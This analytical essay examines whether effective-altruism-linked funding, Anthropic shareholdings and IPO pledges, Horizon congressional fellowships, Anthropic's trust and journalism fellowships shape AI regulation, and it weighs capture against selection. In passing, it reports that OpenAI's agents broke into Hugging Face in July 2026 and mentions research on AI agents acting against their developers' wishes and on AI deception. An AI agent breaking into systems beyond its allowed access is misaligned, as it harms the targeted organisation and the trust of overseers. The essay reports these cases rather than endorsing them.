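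In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) raise nearly the opposite worry, that companies use safety work to escape regulation. Drawing on the legal scholar Tim Wu, they distinguish between avoiding existing laws and influencing future ones. Encryption and synthetic data can help with avoidance. For example, a company that trains a model on artificially generated records may try to bypass the consent it would need for real people's data. Safety evaluations and the alignment of models with human intentions can influence future laws by making companies look like the technical authorities and voluntary standards seem sufficient.

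Yew and Judge's examples include Amodei's 2024 response to SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that Newsom later vetoed. Amodei wrote that the young science of AI evaluation was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 to concentrate on developing such evaluations. Yew and Judge don't argue that the techniques fail to protect people, but even a scientifically sound evaluation can be a convenient reason to postpone a law.

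This supports part of the distraction version, since the companies end up with less regulation. But SB 1047 was about catastrophic risk, so in that case safety work served as an argument against a law on the same danger that supposedly distracts regulators. Yew and Judge also include open-source releases among the techniques, because companies use them to seek exemptions, which means the developers who complain most about capture can use these techniques too.

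### What we should expect to see

The innocent explanation is that donors, researchers and many company employees support rules because they believe AI could kill everyone. This could be true even if they are mistaken and some companies happen to benefit. Donors would make many of the same grants to think tanks whether this explanation or either of the two accusations were true, so the grants are poor evidence for deciding between them. The details of bills are better evidence, especially when combined with evidence of private lobbying. But companies generally oppose laws that cost them money, so lobbying against a privacy bill supports the accusation of distraction only if talk of extinction helped the lobbying succeed.

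| Evidence | Competitor version | Distraction version | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Donors pay for work on licences and thresholds, and drop groups whose proposals would hurt the companies they invested in | Donors pay for work on catastrophe, and groups that worked on present harms change subject to get the money | Donors pay for work on catastrophe, including by groups that attack frontier developers or want to stop them |
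| Bills | High fixed costs with weak exemptions, easy treatment for existing models, or duties that open models can't meet | Voluntary promises or duties that start only with future systems, while bills on present harms stall or a federal law displaces state laws on them (preemption) | Duties fall mainly on the largest developers, and bills on present harms succeed or fail for other reasons |
| Lobbying | Large developers ask for costly rules and resist exemptions, while startups and open-source developers object | Companies warn of extinction and use the warning to resist laws on present harms | Safety groups often want stricter rules than the companies will accept, and the two lobby against each other |
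| Public attention | Fear concentrates on open models and new competitors | Interest in present harms falls as talk of extinction increases, even after allowing for other news | Interest follows new capabilities and accidents, and concern about both kinds of harm can rise together |

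## Financial records of grants, investments and shareholdings

Financial records can prove that the ties exist and show roughly what a donor stands to gain or lose, but they can't show influence or intent.

Coefficient Giving publishes a database of the grants it recommends. Good Ventures, as an American private foundation, has to file a yearly tax return listing its assets and grant recipients. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator, ahead of its first sale of shares to the public. The document explains who controls the company and how many shares each co-founder owns. A rich couple could own a small stake privately, or give it to a non-profit they don't name, without it having to appear in any of these records.

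### From gifts to shares

Donors were funding both warnings about AI and companies that build it well before Anthropic existed. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, describes how the investor Peter Thiel became the lead donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to work on the risk of human extinction from AI. The institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced Thiel to Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind, and Thiel became DeepMind's first investor.

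Open Philanthropy's $30 million for OpenAI in 2017 was a donation, since OpenAI was still a non-profit and had no shares to sell. OpenAI had raised about $130 million in donations by 2019, so this grant may have been nearly a quarter of the total. It also came with a seat on OpenAI's board. Because the money was a donation, Open Philanthropy earned nothing from it when OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in the world. The grant therefore gives little support to the idea that the donors were after money, although it is good evidence of a tie between the two organizations.

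Anthropic was a company from the start, so its early backers bought shares. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led its first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. He is also the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants to groups working on existential risk. It is much less clear what has happened to his shares than to the other two early stakes that critics mention.

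FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, invested $500 million in Anthropic. After FTX collapsed, its administrators sold the stake in 2024 for $884 million and used the money to repay customers, according to Fortune (2025). The $884 million may leave out a smaller sale later that year. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the stake at roughly 8% of the company and identifies the buyers as institutional investors. FTX's money helped Anthropic grow, but since the sale, the investment has given nobody in the effective altruism movement a financial reason to favour the company.

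Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic matters most, because he and Cari Tuna also fund most of Coefficient Giving's grants. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a *New York Times* report that Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and served as a non-voting board observer. A spokesman told the newspaper that the couple had moved their stake into a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling the stock. He declined to name the non-profit.

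Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* reports instead that the couple moved only $500 million of the stake, in November 2025. The spokesman is probably better informed than a reference site, though he speaks for an interested party. If the site is right, the couple may still own some Anthropic shares themselves.

### How large the stake is

Nobody has published how many shares Moskovitz holds. US rules require a company that is going public to name anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares, and his holding is probably much smaller. The filings can still be used to calculate what a holding of any given size would be worth.

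*Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites Anthropic's filing, in which 846.8 million shares equal 5% of the company. This implies a total of about 16.9 billion shares, of which the seven co-founders own 1.69 billion. They have promised to give away 80% of their shares, and the promised portion was worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Dividing $112 billion by the roughly 1.35 billion promised shares gives a price of about $83 a share.

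In June 2024 Good Ventures had assets of $7.94 billion, and it had spent $377 million on charity in the previous twelve months. These figures come from its tax returns, which ProPublica collects in *Good Ventures Foundation*.

| Share of Anthropic | Value at $83 a share | Compared with the foundation's assets | Compared with a year of its giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | $2.1 billion | 0.27 times | 6 times |
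| 0.5% | $7.0 billion | 0.9 times | 19 times |
| 1% | $14.1 billion | 1.8 times | 37 times |

The *Times* wrote that the stake would be worth "billions of dollars", so the first row is probably close to the minimum. A holding of 0.56% would be worth as much as everything Good Ventures owned in June 2024. Longterm Wiki estimates the holding at 0.8% to 2.5%, or $11 billion to $35 billion, but that range is a guess and the argument doesn't depend on it.

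The last column understates how large the stake is relative to AI grants, since the $377 million also paid for malaria prevention, farm animal welfare and other causes. But the table compares a 2026 share price with 2024 accounts, and the couple's giving has grown a lot since then. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, mostly but not only from the couple's fortune. At that rate, a 0.15% stake would still cover a full year of grants across all causes.

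The donors behind the largest funder of AI safety work had, at least until 2025, a very large financial interest in one frontier developer, Anthropic. The interest was small when they acquired it. Longterm Wiki guesses that Moskovitz invested between $20 million and $50 million in the first two rounds. Good Ventures had assets of $4.4 billion in June 2021, so the investment would have been about 1% of that at most. The couple also funded work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed. A wish to protect the shares can't explain those early grants, although it could have influenced later ones.

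Other investors have far more money at stake in Anthropic than Moskovitz does. Augment puts Amazon's commitments at up to $33 billion, some of it dependent on milestones, and Google is another large shareholder. If shareholders shape AI policy for Anthropic's benefit, these two companies have a stronger motive than Moskovitz and many more lobbyists.

### Grants to think tanks and fellowships

In the year to June 2023, Good Ventures paid $17.89 million to Georgetown University for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, $11.84 million to the Horizon Institute for Public Service and $10.5 million to RAND. These amounts come from GrantExec's database entry *Good Ventures Foundation*, which dates them to 2024, but its total for the foundation's assets matches Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for the year to June 2023.

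The three payments total $40.2 million, about an eighth of what the foundation paid in grants that year. The Georgetown payment was the largest of the foundation's 262 grants, and the median grant was $450,000. ChatGPT came out that year, and governments were just starting to write rules for systems like it, so the foundation was paying for policy advice on a large scale when that advice was most likely to matter.

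Connecting the money to particular advice is much harder. Good Ventures described its payments to Horizon and RAND as general support, which a recipient can spend on whatever it likes. That gives the recipient more freedom than a grant for a specific project, but losing the grant could hurt every part of the organisation. The loss would affect Horizon much more than RAND, because Horizon is young and small, while RAND also has federal funding.

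The return also includes a question about whether the foundation tried to influence legislation during the year, and Good Ventures answered no. That answer could be true even if its grantees had a great deal of influence on legislation, because American law generally allows a private foundation to give unrestricted money to a charity that does some lobbying, provided the foundation doesn't set the money aside for that purpose.

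### The circular dependence

Critics connect the grants to the shareholdings. They argue that the donors have an interest in Anthropic's success, and that the donors' foundation pays groups that test Anthropic's models or advise governments on how to regulate the company. In the critics' view, those groups would struggle without the money, so they have a reason to avoid conclusions that would badly damage Anthropic.

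All of this can happen without anyone giving an instruction. A director can guess what a funder would dislike, and groups whose work suits the company may grow faster than the others. Some effective altruists share this worry and compare the arrangement to a drug company paying the institute that evaluates its drugs. Even if the researchers are honest and the drugs are good, the institute would find it harder to report that a drug doesn't work.

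Stan (2026) puts the argument most sharply in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, writing that "independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". This overstates the position in 2026. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna set up Good Ventures to give away his Facebook fortune. The foundation could still pay most of its grants if Anthropic's shares became worthless. So far, the dependence is on donors who also had a stake in Anthropic, which is less direct than dependence on Anthropic's money.

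*Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) reports that critics blame the network for a coordinated campaign of alarm about AI. This accusation also fits poorly with the idea that the shares influence the grants. If they did, we would expect grantees to go easy on Anthropic or to favour rules that hurt its rivals more. General alarm about AI benefits a shareholder only if it leads to such rules.

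**Redwood Research**, a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI systems under human control, depends heavily on Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to it totalling $9.42 million in 2021, and another $10.7 million over 18 months in 2022. Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research* (2026) records $5.3 million in June 2023, and Smith reports $36 million in November 2025. These four grant rounds total $61.4 million. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that this kind of safety infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

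When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI chose Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the incident. OpenAI was Anthropic's main rival, so the circular argument implies, unlike in the usual case, that a group wanting to please a funder with an interest in Anthropic would be too hard on the company it was investigating. OpenAI presumably knew who funded Redwood and hired it anyway. Comparing what Redwood writes about similar incidents at the two companies could reveal bias, but the grant records alone can't.

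**METR.** Companies and governments use METR's tests to judge how dangerous a model might be. According to Longterm Wiki, METR began as the evaluations project of the Alignment Research Center. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy awarded the center $1.25 million over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*.

METR has since found most of its named supporters elsewhere. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced money for a joint project with RAND from a funding initiative housed at the conference organiser TED. METR also lists as supporters the Pew and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences, the UK government's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The list includes pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy, which has close links to effective altruism.

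METR has also tightened its rules about whose money it takes. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, provided they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's fundraising page now rules out any donation made or directed by a frontier developer's employee. The rule is expensive for METR because thousands of Anthropic employees are now becoming rich and starting to look for charities.

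The same post pointed to a dependence that doesn't appear in donor lists. AI companies give METR free access to their models, and METR's founder wrote that the organisation was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR's *Why donate?* describes a recent report on the danger of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR couldn't do that kind of work if the companies stopped cooperating. This gives the companies some power over an evaluator regardless of who funds it, and that power doesn't depend on effective altruism.

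One funder seems to have provided most of the money committed to the research group FAR.AI in 2025, so counting its funders can mislead. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), lists several principal supporters for those commitments. But Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* records a single Open Philanthropy grant of $28.7 million over three years, made in September 2025, partly to pay for a team working on AI governance. Another listed supporter, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is itself a Coefficient Giving grantee.

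### Replies to the charge

Moskovitz's best reply is that he gave the shares away. If the spokesman's account is accurate, the couple gave up an asset that would have made them billions of dollars richer, which people don't usually do if they are funding think tanks to increase the value of their shares.

But the transfer doesn't remove the interest completely. If the non-profit sells the shares and spends the money on causes the couple care about, a higher share price would pay for more malaria nets and safety research, so the couple would still have an unselfish reason to want Anthropic to do well. And while the non-profit stays anonymous, outsiders can't check who controls it or whether it funds any of the groups that assess Anthropic.

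Moskovitz has also criticised the company publicly. When its shares began trading in November 2026, he told the *Times* that "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing" and that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". An investor trying to raise the share price on its first day would be unlikely to say this. His comments are weaker evidence than the gift, because a statement requires little sacrifice and a slowdown that covered every company could make all of them more profitable.

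Funders also disclose conflicts of interest. When Open Philanthropy announced its OpenAI grant in 2017, it disclosed that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, had close personal ties to OpenAI researchers. On its page about the 2021 Redwood grants, it named the employee who investigated them and noted that Redwood's staff had reviewed the page before publication. These disclosures help outsiders decide how far to trust a grant, but the same people still make the decision. Barring anyone with a stake in Anthropic from involvement in grants to organizations that evaluate the company would do more than disclosure does.

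Berger denies that Coefficient Giving belongs to Anthropic's circle. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", he told Smith, adding that it works on many of the same issues as the foundation OpenAI set up. He also argued that philanthropists should pay for this work because governments move slowly and "you don't necessarily want" companies regulating themselves. Smith nonetheless describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for their donations, so Berger has an interest in good relations with them.

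Defenders also say that the money reaches people who cause problems for AI companies. Longterm Wiki's *Palisade Research* records $2.1 million in 2025 for a group that studies hacking, deception and persuasion by AI systems, work that is unflattering to developers. This is weak evidence against the idea that Coefficient Giving funds only friendly research, because a company that advertises its concern for safety might welcome such findings, especially about other companies' models. Grants to groups that want to stop frontier development altogether would be stronger evidence.

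Open Philanthropy gave the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, a $423,500 "exit grant", a final payment that helps a group manage without the funder. Open Philanthropy did not explain on the grant page why it ended the funding, and foundations end grants for many reasons. Checking whether it drops groups to punish unwelcome policy views, as an accuser might suspect, would require comparing the positions of all the groups it dropped with those of the groups it kept.

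### The co-founders' pledges and the money to come

Anthropic began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised $112 billion to charity, 14 times what Good Ventures owned in mid-2024. Anthropic has also put the 846.8 million shares that Lichtenberg found in its filing into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price.

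Anthropic's 5,300 employees are likely to give a lot as well, and Pollard reports that the company matches their gifts of shares with its own shares. Existing shareholders bear some of the cost. In *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg reports a charitable expense in the figures the company showed prospective investors. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving.

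Money on this scale makes the circular argument much stronger. If the co-founders spent a tenth of their pledge each year and 1% of that went to AI policy and evaluation, it would come to $112 million a year, nearly three times what the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Horizon and RAND together received from Good Ventures in the year to June 2023. The pledge consists of Anthropic shares, so a law that cut the share price by 10% would cut the pledge by about $11 billion. A think tank that hoped for some of the money would therefore have a direct interest in the law's failure. Stan's description could fit the next few years much better than it fits the past.

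The money may arrive slowly, and a good part may never arrive. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Much of the money that does arrive will go to other causes. Charities preparing for it include GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, and Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which mainly supports global health charities, to $1 billion, partly because it expected more money for such work.

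Organisations that lost money when FTX collapsed are also cautious because the exchange's creditors were able to demand some of its charitable grants back. Transformer reports the view that nobody could reclaim donations from Anthropic's employees, even if the whole AI industry collapsed, because the employees earned their shares legitimately.

Critics object to the donors themselves as well as to dependence on them. Shultz (2026) argues in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that effective altruists think they know better than everyone else where their wealth should go. This is mainly a complaint about rich people's power over public life, and it would apply even if all the money went to vaccines.

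The pledges would still leave the co-founders with an interest in the company, since each would keep about $4 billion after giving away 80%. They would also keep control, because a company they own together will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, whatever happens to their other shares. A co-founder could therefore give away nearly everything and still have a large say in what Anthropic asks of governments, although a separate trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects most of the board.

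Future gifts may also be harder to trace than past ones. Dario Amodei has already put 4.6 million shares, worth about $380 million at the offering price, into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. He no longer owns the shares, though Lichtenberg notes that he still votes them. The charities that run these funds have to publish the grants they make, but not which donor recommended each one. Good Ventures has to list every grant it pays, which is how critics documented its ties to think tanks in detail. If Anthropic's new millionaires give mainly through donor-advised funds, outsiders won't be able to compile a similar list for them.

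## Careers, fellowships and board seats

Critics cite shared personnel as well as funding. Staff have moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, heads of think tanks have helped to choose Anthropic's directors, and a non-profit that Open Philanthropy started pays the salaries of people who work for senators. Hardly anyone disputes these facts, but people disagree about whether they suggest coordination or only reflect a small field in which many people have worked together.

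### How a Horizon fellowship works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service began as a project inside Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* puts the cost of the first class at $2.87 million, or about $191,000 a fellow. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, had worked as a contractor at OpenAI for a few months and then helped launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot recalls that technical people with no policy experience kept applying to the center, that hiring them was risky, and that very few programmes could train them.

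Getting a placement takes most of a year. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces the call for the 2027 class. Candidates answer written questions, sit interviews, supply references and do a short paid work test. Those accepted train part-time from January to March, mostly online, in how the federal government works and how to write memos. In April and May they look for a host. Fellows decide which offices to approach, Horizon introduces them and helps them prepare, and most receive several offers. A placement normally lasts a year and can run to two. Some fellows split the time between hosts. Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O’Neil (’25) Enters the Policy World* describes a biosecurity graduate who planned to start at a think tank and then move to the executive branch.

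Horizon pays the salary, and the host supervises and directs the work. The base salary for the 2027 class is $130,000, up from $105,000 in 2023. Junior fellows get $78,000 and can go only to think tanks. A new grade of senior fellow, paid at least $190,000, will typically lead projects and advise senior decision-makers.

Lazzaro says the legal basis is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets non-profits pay for fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Under the House ethics manual, an office may not give a fellow duties that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor, apart from broadening the fellow's own knowledge. That rule is much harder to apply to Horizon than to an aircraft maker whose fellow works on aircraft contracts, because Horizon sells nothing and its original funder would "benefit" mainly by seeing a policy it likes become law. Horizon adds no limits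 on subject matter, and Zwetsloot says the fellow and the host decide what to work on.

### How many fellows, and where

The first class had 15 fellows, ten working on AI and five on biosecurity. Open Philanthropy listed them all with their placements: ten at think tanks, three in the executive branch and two in Congress. One of the two in Congress was an astrophysicist from the chipmaker Nvidia, who joined Senator Martin Heinrich's office in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

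By October 2023 the controversy centred on the Senate placements. Besides Blumenthal, the senators with fellows were Schumer's three leads on AI: Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Other fellows worked for the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Science Committee and the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and expected another 35, its largest class so far, to start in 2026, according to its January 2026 job advert, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). Excluding the first 15 fellows, it placed at least 65 from 2023 to 2025, or about 22 a year.

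Most of the fellows never worked for a member of Congress. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, written after August 2025, counts nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. But one fellow working for Heinrich in 2023 may have had more influence than ten at think tanks.

Some fellows worked on present harms, which we would not expect if the fellowship served to distract regulators from them. One fellow from the first class joined a project on equity in civic technology at the Center for Democracy and Technology, and another helped run the health department's programme of free Covid tests and masks. Zwetsloot also mentions fellows who audited AI tools for equity. These few examples don't show how most fellows spent their time.

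The best argument that these ties serve to hinder competitors involves computer chips. Horizon's profiles describe two fellows who worked on export controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the bureau that administers the controls. Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. Frontier developers need enormous numbers of these chips, so such a law could help them against Chinese rivals. But Banks's office didn't answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill, and a Republican senator would probably be tough on China without a fellow's influence. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that some fellows are sceptical of export controls.

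### The conflict-of-interest charge

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, says the AI industry is "inserting its staffers into Congress to potentially write new laws", which he calls a conflict of interest. According to TYT (2023), an online news programme, he thinks fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, or draft legislation or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers could conceivably gain.

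Horizon has responded that the fellowship serves no particular policy goals and that ideology plays no part in choosing fellows, according to the Washington Examiner. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon turns down money from anyone who wants to use the programme to influence specific policy outcomes. He denied that fellows from AI companies come in friendly to the industry, and said that some former employees are quite critical because of what they saw there.

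Stretton's rule would be hard to put into practice. A foundation that cares enough about AI to pay for experts will nearly always have views on AI policy, so a strict reading would stop its fellows from doing the job the office took them on to do. By referring to "the AI industry", Stretton also fails to distinguish the foundation from the companies. But the foundation's donors did own part of Anthropic, so his objection has more force here than it would against a charity for the blind that paid for a fellow on disability law.

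Horizon's answer is also incomplete, because it can refuse to screen for ideology and still end up with a class of fellows whose views lean one way. Horizon chose AI and biotechnology as its subjects, and both are among the movement's main worries about human extinction. People who already share those worries have more reason to apply. The fellows then spend about ten weeks learning who matters in Washington from speakers Horizon has invited. All this could affect which problems a fellow thinks are urgent, even though nobody is required to hold a policy position.

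### Fellowships that other people pay for

Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until 1995, when it closed the office to save money. The office produced about 750 reports and cost $22 million in its final year. Irwin, a reporter at the AI newsletter Transformer, found that as late as October 2026 apparently no member of the House employed anyone to work only on AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran says in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign* (Irwin, 2026) that he is about to become the first House member to hire someone for that work.

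Congressional offices without their own experts often ask technology companies for help, so a senator who loses a Horizon fellow may well rely on a lobbyist's briefing instead. As a congressional aide, Travis Moore had to work out his boss's position on a complicated cybersecurity bill. Nobody in Congress could answer his questions, so he went to a big technology company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable". He later founded TechCongress to place technologists on Capitol Hill.

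*Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) describes several of the other programmes. The oldest belongs to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society that has sent fellows to Congress for 50 years.

| Programme | Fellows | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 35 in 2026 | Open Philanthropy at first, then other foundations and donors as well |
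| AAAS, main programme | More than 270 in 2023 | Mostly the federal government, science foundations and non-profits |
| AAAS, AI fellows | 6 in 2023 | About 35% from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia |
| TechCongress | 15 in 2026 | Foundations such as Knight and Ford, with no company money in 2022 or 2023 |
| Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, technology fellows | 2 in 2023 | One fellowship "presented by" Google, the other by Facebook |

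The six AI fellows are a much more direct example of industry influence than anything at Horizon. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, proposed the fellowships to the head of AAAS at a dinner in July 2023. He then wrote to friends who ran AI companies asking for money, and the fellows were in Senate offices by October. AAAS says that the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where they went. Stretton compared the arrangement to big banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee.

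Two of the six went to Heinrich and Rounds, who already had fellows funded by Open Philanthropy. Crediting or blaming Open Philanthropy for what those senators did on AI in 2024 therefore requires separating the influence of its fellows from that of colleagues partly paid by Microsoft and OpenAI.

Even the alternatives to Horizon have received money from it. Horizon gave AAAS $150,000 to help launch the AI fellowships, and Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE*, a page of grant data, lists $240,000 for TechCongress and $544,000 for the Federation of American Scientists, which has paid for technology staff in the executive branch. A critic could read these grants as a network spreading, but they also make some sense for an organisation that wants more technical people in government, whoever employs them.

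Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, considers private fellowships broadly useful. But in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, he asks why Congress is "leaning on the tech private sector" for expertise when it could simply hire people. Fellows also tend to leave after a year or two. Moore said that two-thirds of TechCongress fellows wanted to stay in Congress and just under a third could. Horizon says over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs, a broader category than jobs in Congress. Any effect Horizon has on policy could therefore last long after the fellowship.

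### From the funder to the company

The husband mentioned in the White House memo is Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy for years. In 2017 he took the seat on OpenAI's board that came with the foundation's grant. He was then engaged to Daniela Amodei, whom he married that year, and shared a house with her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI.

| Person | Moves |
|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy; OpenAI board, 2017 to 2021; Carnegie Endowment, 2024; Anthropic, January 2025 |
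| Joe Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy, 2019; Anthropic, November 2025 |
| Helen Toner | Open Philanthropy; Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2019; OpenAI board, 2021 to 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2019; White House, 2021; RAND, 2022; Anthropic's trust, until December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI; Alignment Research Center, 2021; Anthropic's trust, until April 2024; US AI Safety Institute, April 2024 |

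Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is the strongest personal link, because married couples usually share money as well as opinions. She co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and he was a leader of the largest funder of AI safety work until he left in 2024. He disclosed that he had a financial interest in Anthropic through her.

Carlsmith's move is more ordinary. He spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy and led a team that studied how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, says his new job is to help design Claude's character and the document that sets out how it should behave. He had published long reports on AI systems that seek power or deceive their makers well before he joined Anthropic, so his salary there can't be the source of those fears. The same reasoning doesn't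 rule out Open Philanthropy's influence, because he worked out his views on AI while employed there. Carlsmith remembers hoping for a chance to do so before he took that job.

A shared background in effective altruism doesn't guarantee loyalty to a company. Toner, who had ties to the movement, was one of the four OpenAI directors who voted in November 2023 to remove Altman as chief executive. He returned within days, and she lost her board seat.

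### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's board. Anthropic created it so that outsiders could hold the company's leaders to their promise to develop AI for the good of humanity. The trust owns a special class of shares that pay nothing but carry votes for directors. When Anthropic described the arrangement in September 2023, the trust elected one director in five and was due to elect a majority later. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

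The trustees' power comes from choosing the directors, who can replace the chief executive. The trustees don't manage the company or direct its lobbying. Under the 2023 version of the trust, a large enough majority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent.

All five of Anthropic's original trustees had some connection to effective altruism. Zach Robinson went on to run the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Neil Buddy Shah had been a managing director at GiveWell. Matheny caused the most concern because he was also running RAND, and he was still a trustee in the autumn of 2023, when RAND staff were advising the White House on its executive order on AI. The Washington Examiner reports that he also once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

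Matheny resigned from the trust that December to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano left the following April for the US AI Safety Institute, the government body set up to test advanced models, including Anthropic's. Both were right to resign over the conflict, but Matheny did so after the executive order was issued.

Later trustees have come from the foreign policy establishment. Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, joined in June 2025, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in January 2026. Neither made his career in effective altruism, but both ran think tanks that advise on AI policy. Some Horizon fellows have worked at Carnegie.

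Since trustees can't own Anthropic's stock, a law that helps the company doesn't make them richer. The concern is closer to what Kwak calls cultural capture. A Carnegie researcher might hesitate to criticize a company whose directors their boss helps choose, and a trustee who hears regularly from Anthropic's executives may come to see their problems as the important ones. To test this, someone could compare what each think tank published about Anthropic's favoured policies before and after its head became a trustee. Agreement alone would prove little, since Fontaine's center supported limits on chip exports to China years before he became a trustee.

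### Journalism fellowships

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains reporters, usually early in their careers, and pays for them to cover AI at established news outlets. Its role in newsrooms is roughly the same as Horizon's in government. Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute have been among its donors. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, cites Tarbell in alleging that Anthropic's allies back organisations that warn about AI.

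Under Tarbell's editorial independence policy, donors have no say over what fellows write, and the host newsroom assigns and edits the stories. This should stop a donor from blocking an article or ordering one. It doesn't affect who applies, or the fact that a newspaper gains a reporter on AI rather than on, say, housing. A fair test would compare Tarbell fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets, both on which subjects they choose and on how they treat them.

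Tarbell also publishes Transformer, so Transformer's reporting on fellowships and on Anthropic's donors comes from inside the network it describes. In October 2026 Transformer ran an article by its editor, Shakeel Hashim, headlined "Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach", which a mouthpiece for Anthropic would not have printed. But the article is what we would expect from people who fear AI more than Anthropic does, so it doesn't help us decide whether such journalism neglects present harms.

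### Selection or influence

Lists of shared employers look more damning than they should, because any small field recruits from itself. Suppose 60 people have worked at one organisation and 50 at another, and both recruited at random from the same pool. The expected number who have worked at both is 60 × 50 divided by the size of the pool. If only 500 people are qualified, that gives six shared names without any coordination. If 50,000 are qualified, it gives 0.06, and six shared names would be very suspicious. These numbers are invented, but in 2019 the pool of people who knew both machine learning and Washington was certainly closer to 500 than to 50,000. People also hire those they know, which produces more overlap than random recruitment would.

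Beliefs add to the effect. Somebody who thinks AI might kill everyone has a reason to apply to Horizon, to take a job at Open Philanthropy and later to work on safety at Anthropic. The three organizations would then share staff and opinions even if none of them changed anybody's mind. This is selection, as distinct from influence, in which the job, the money or colleagues change what a person thinks or does.

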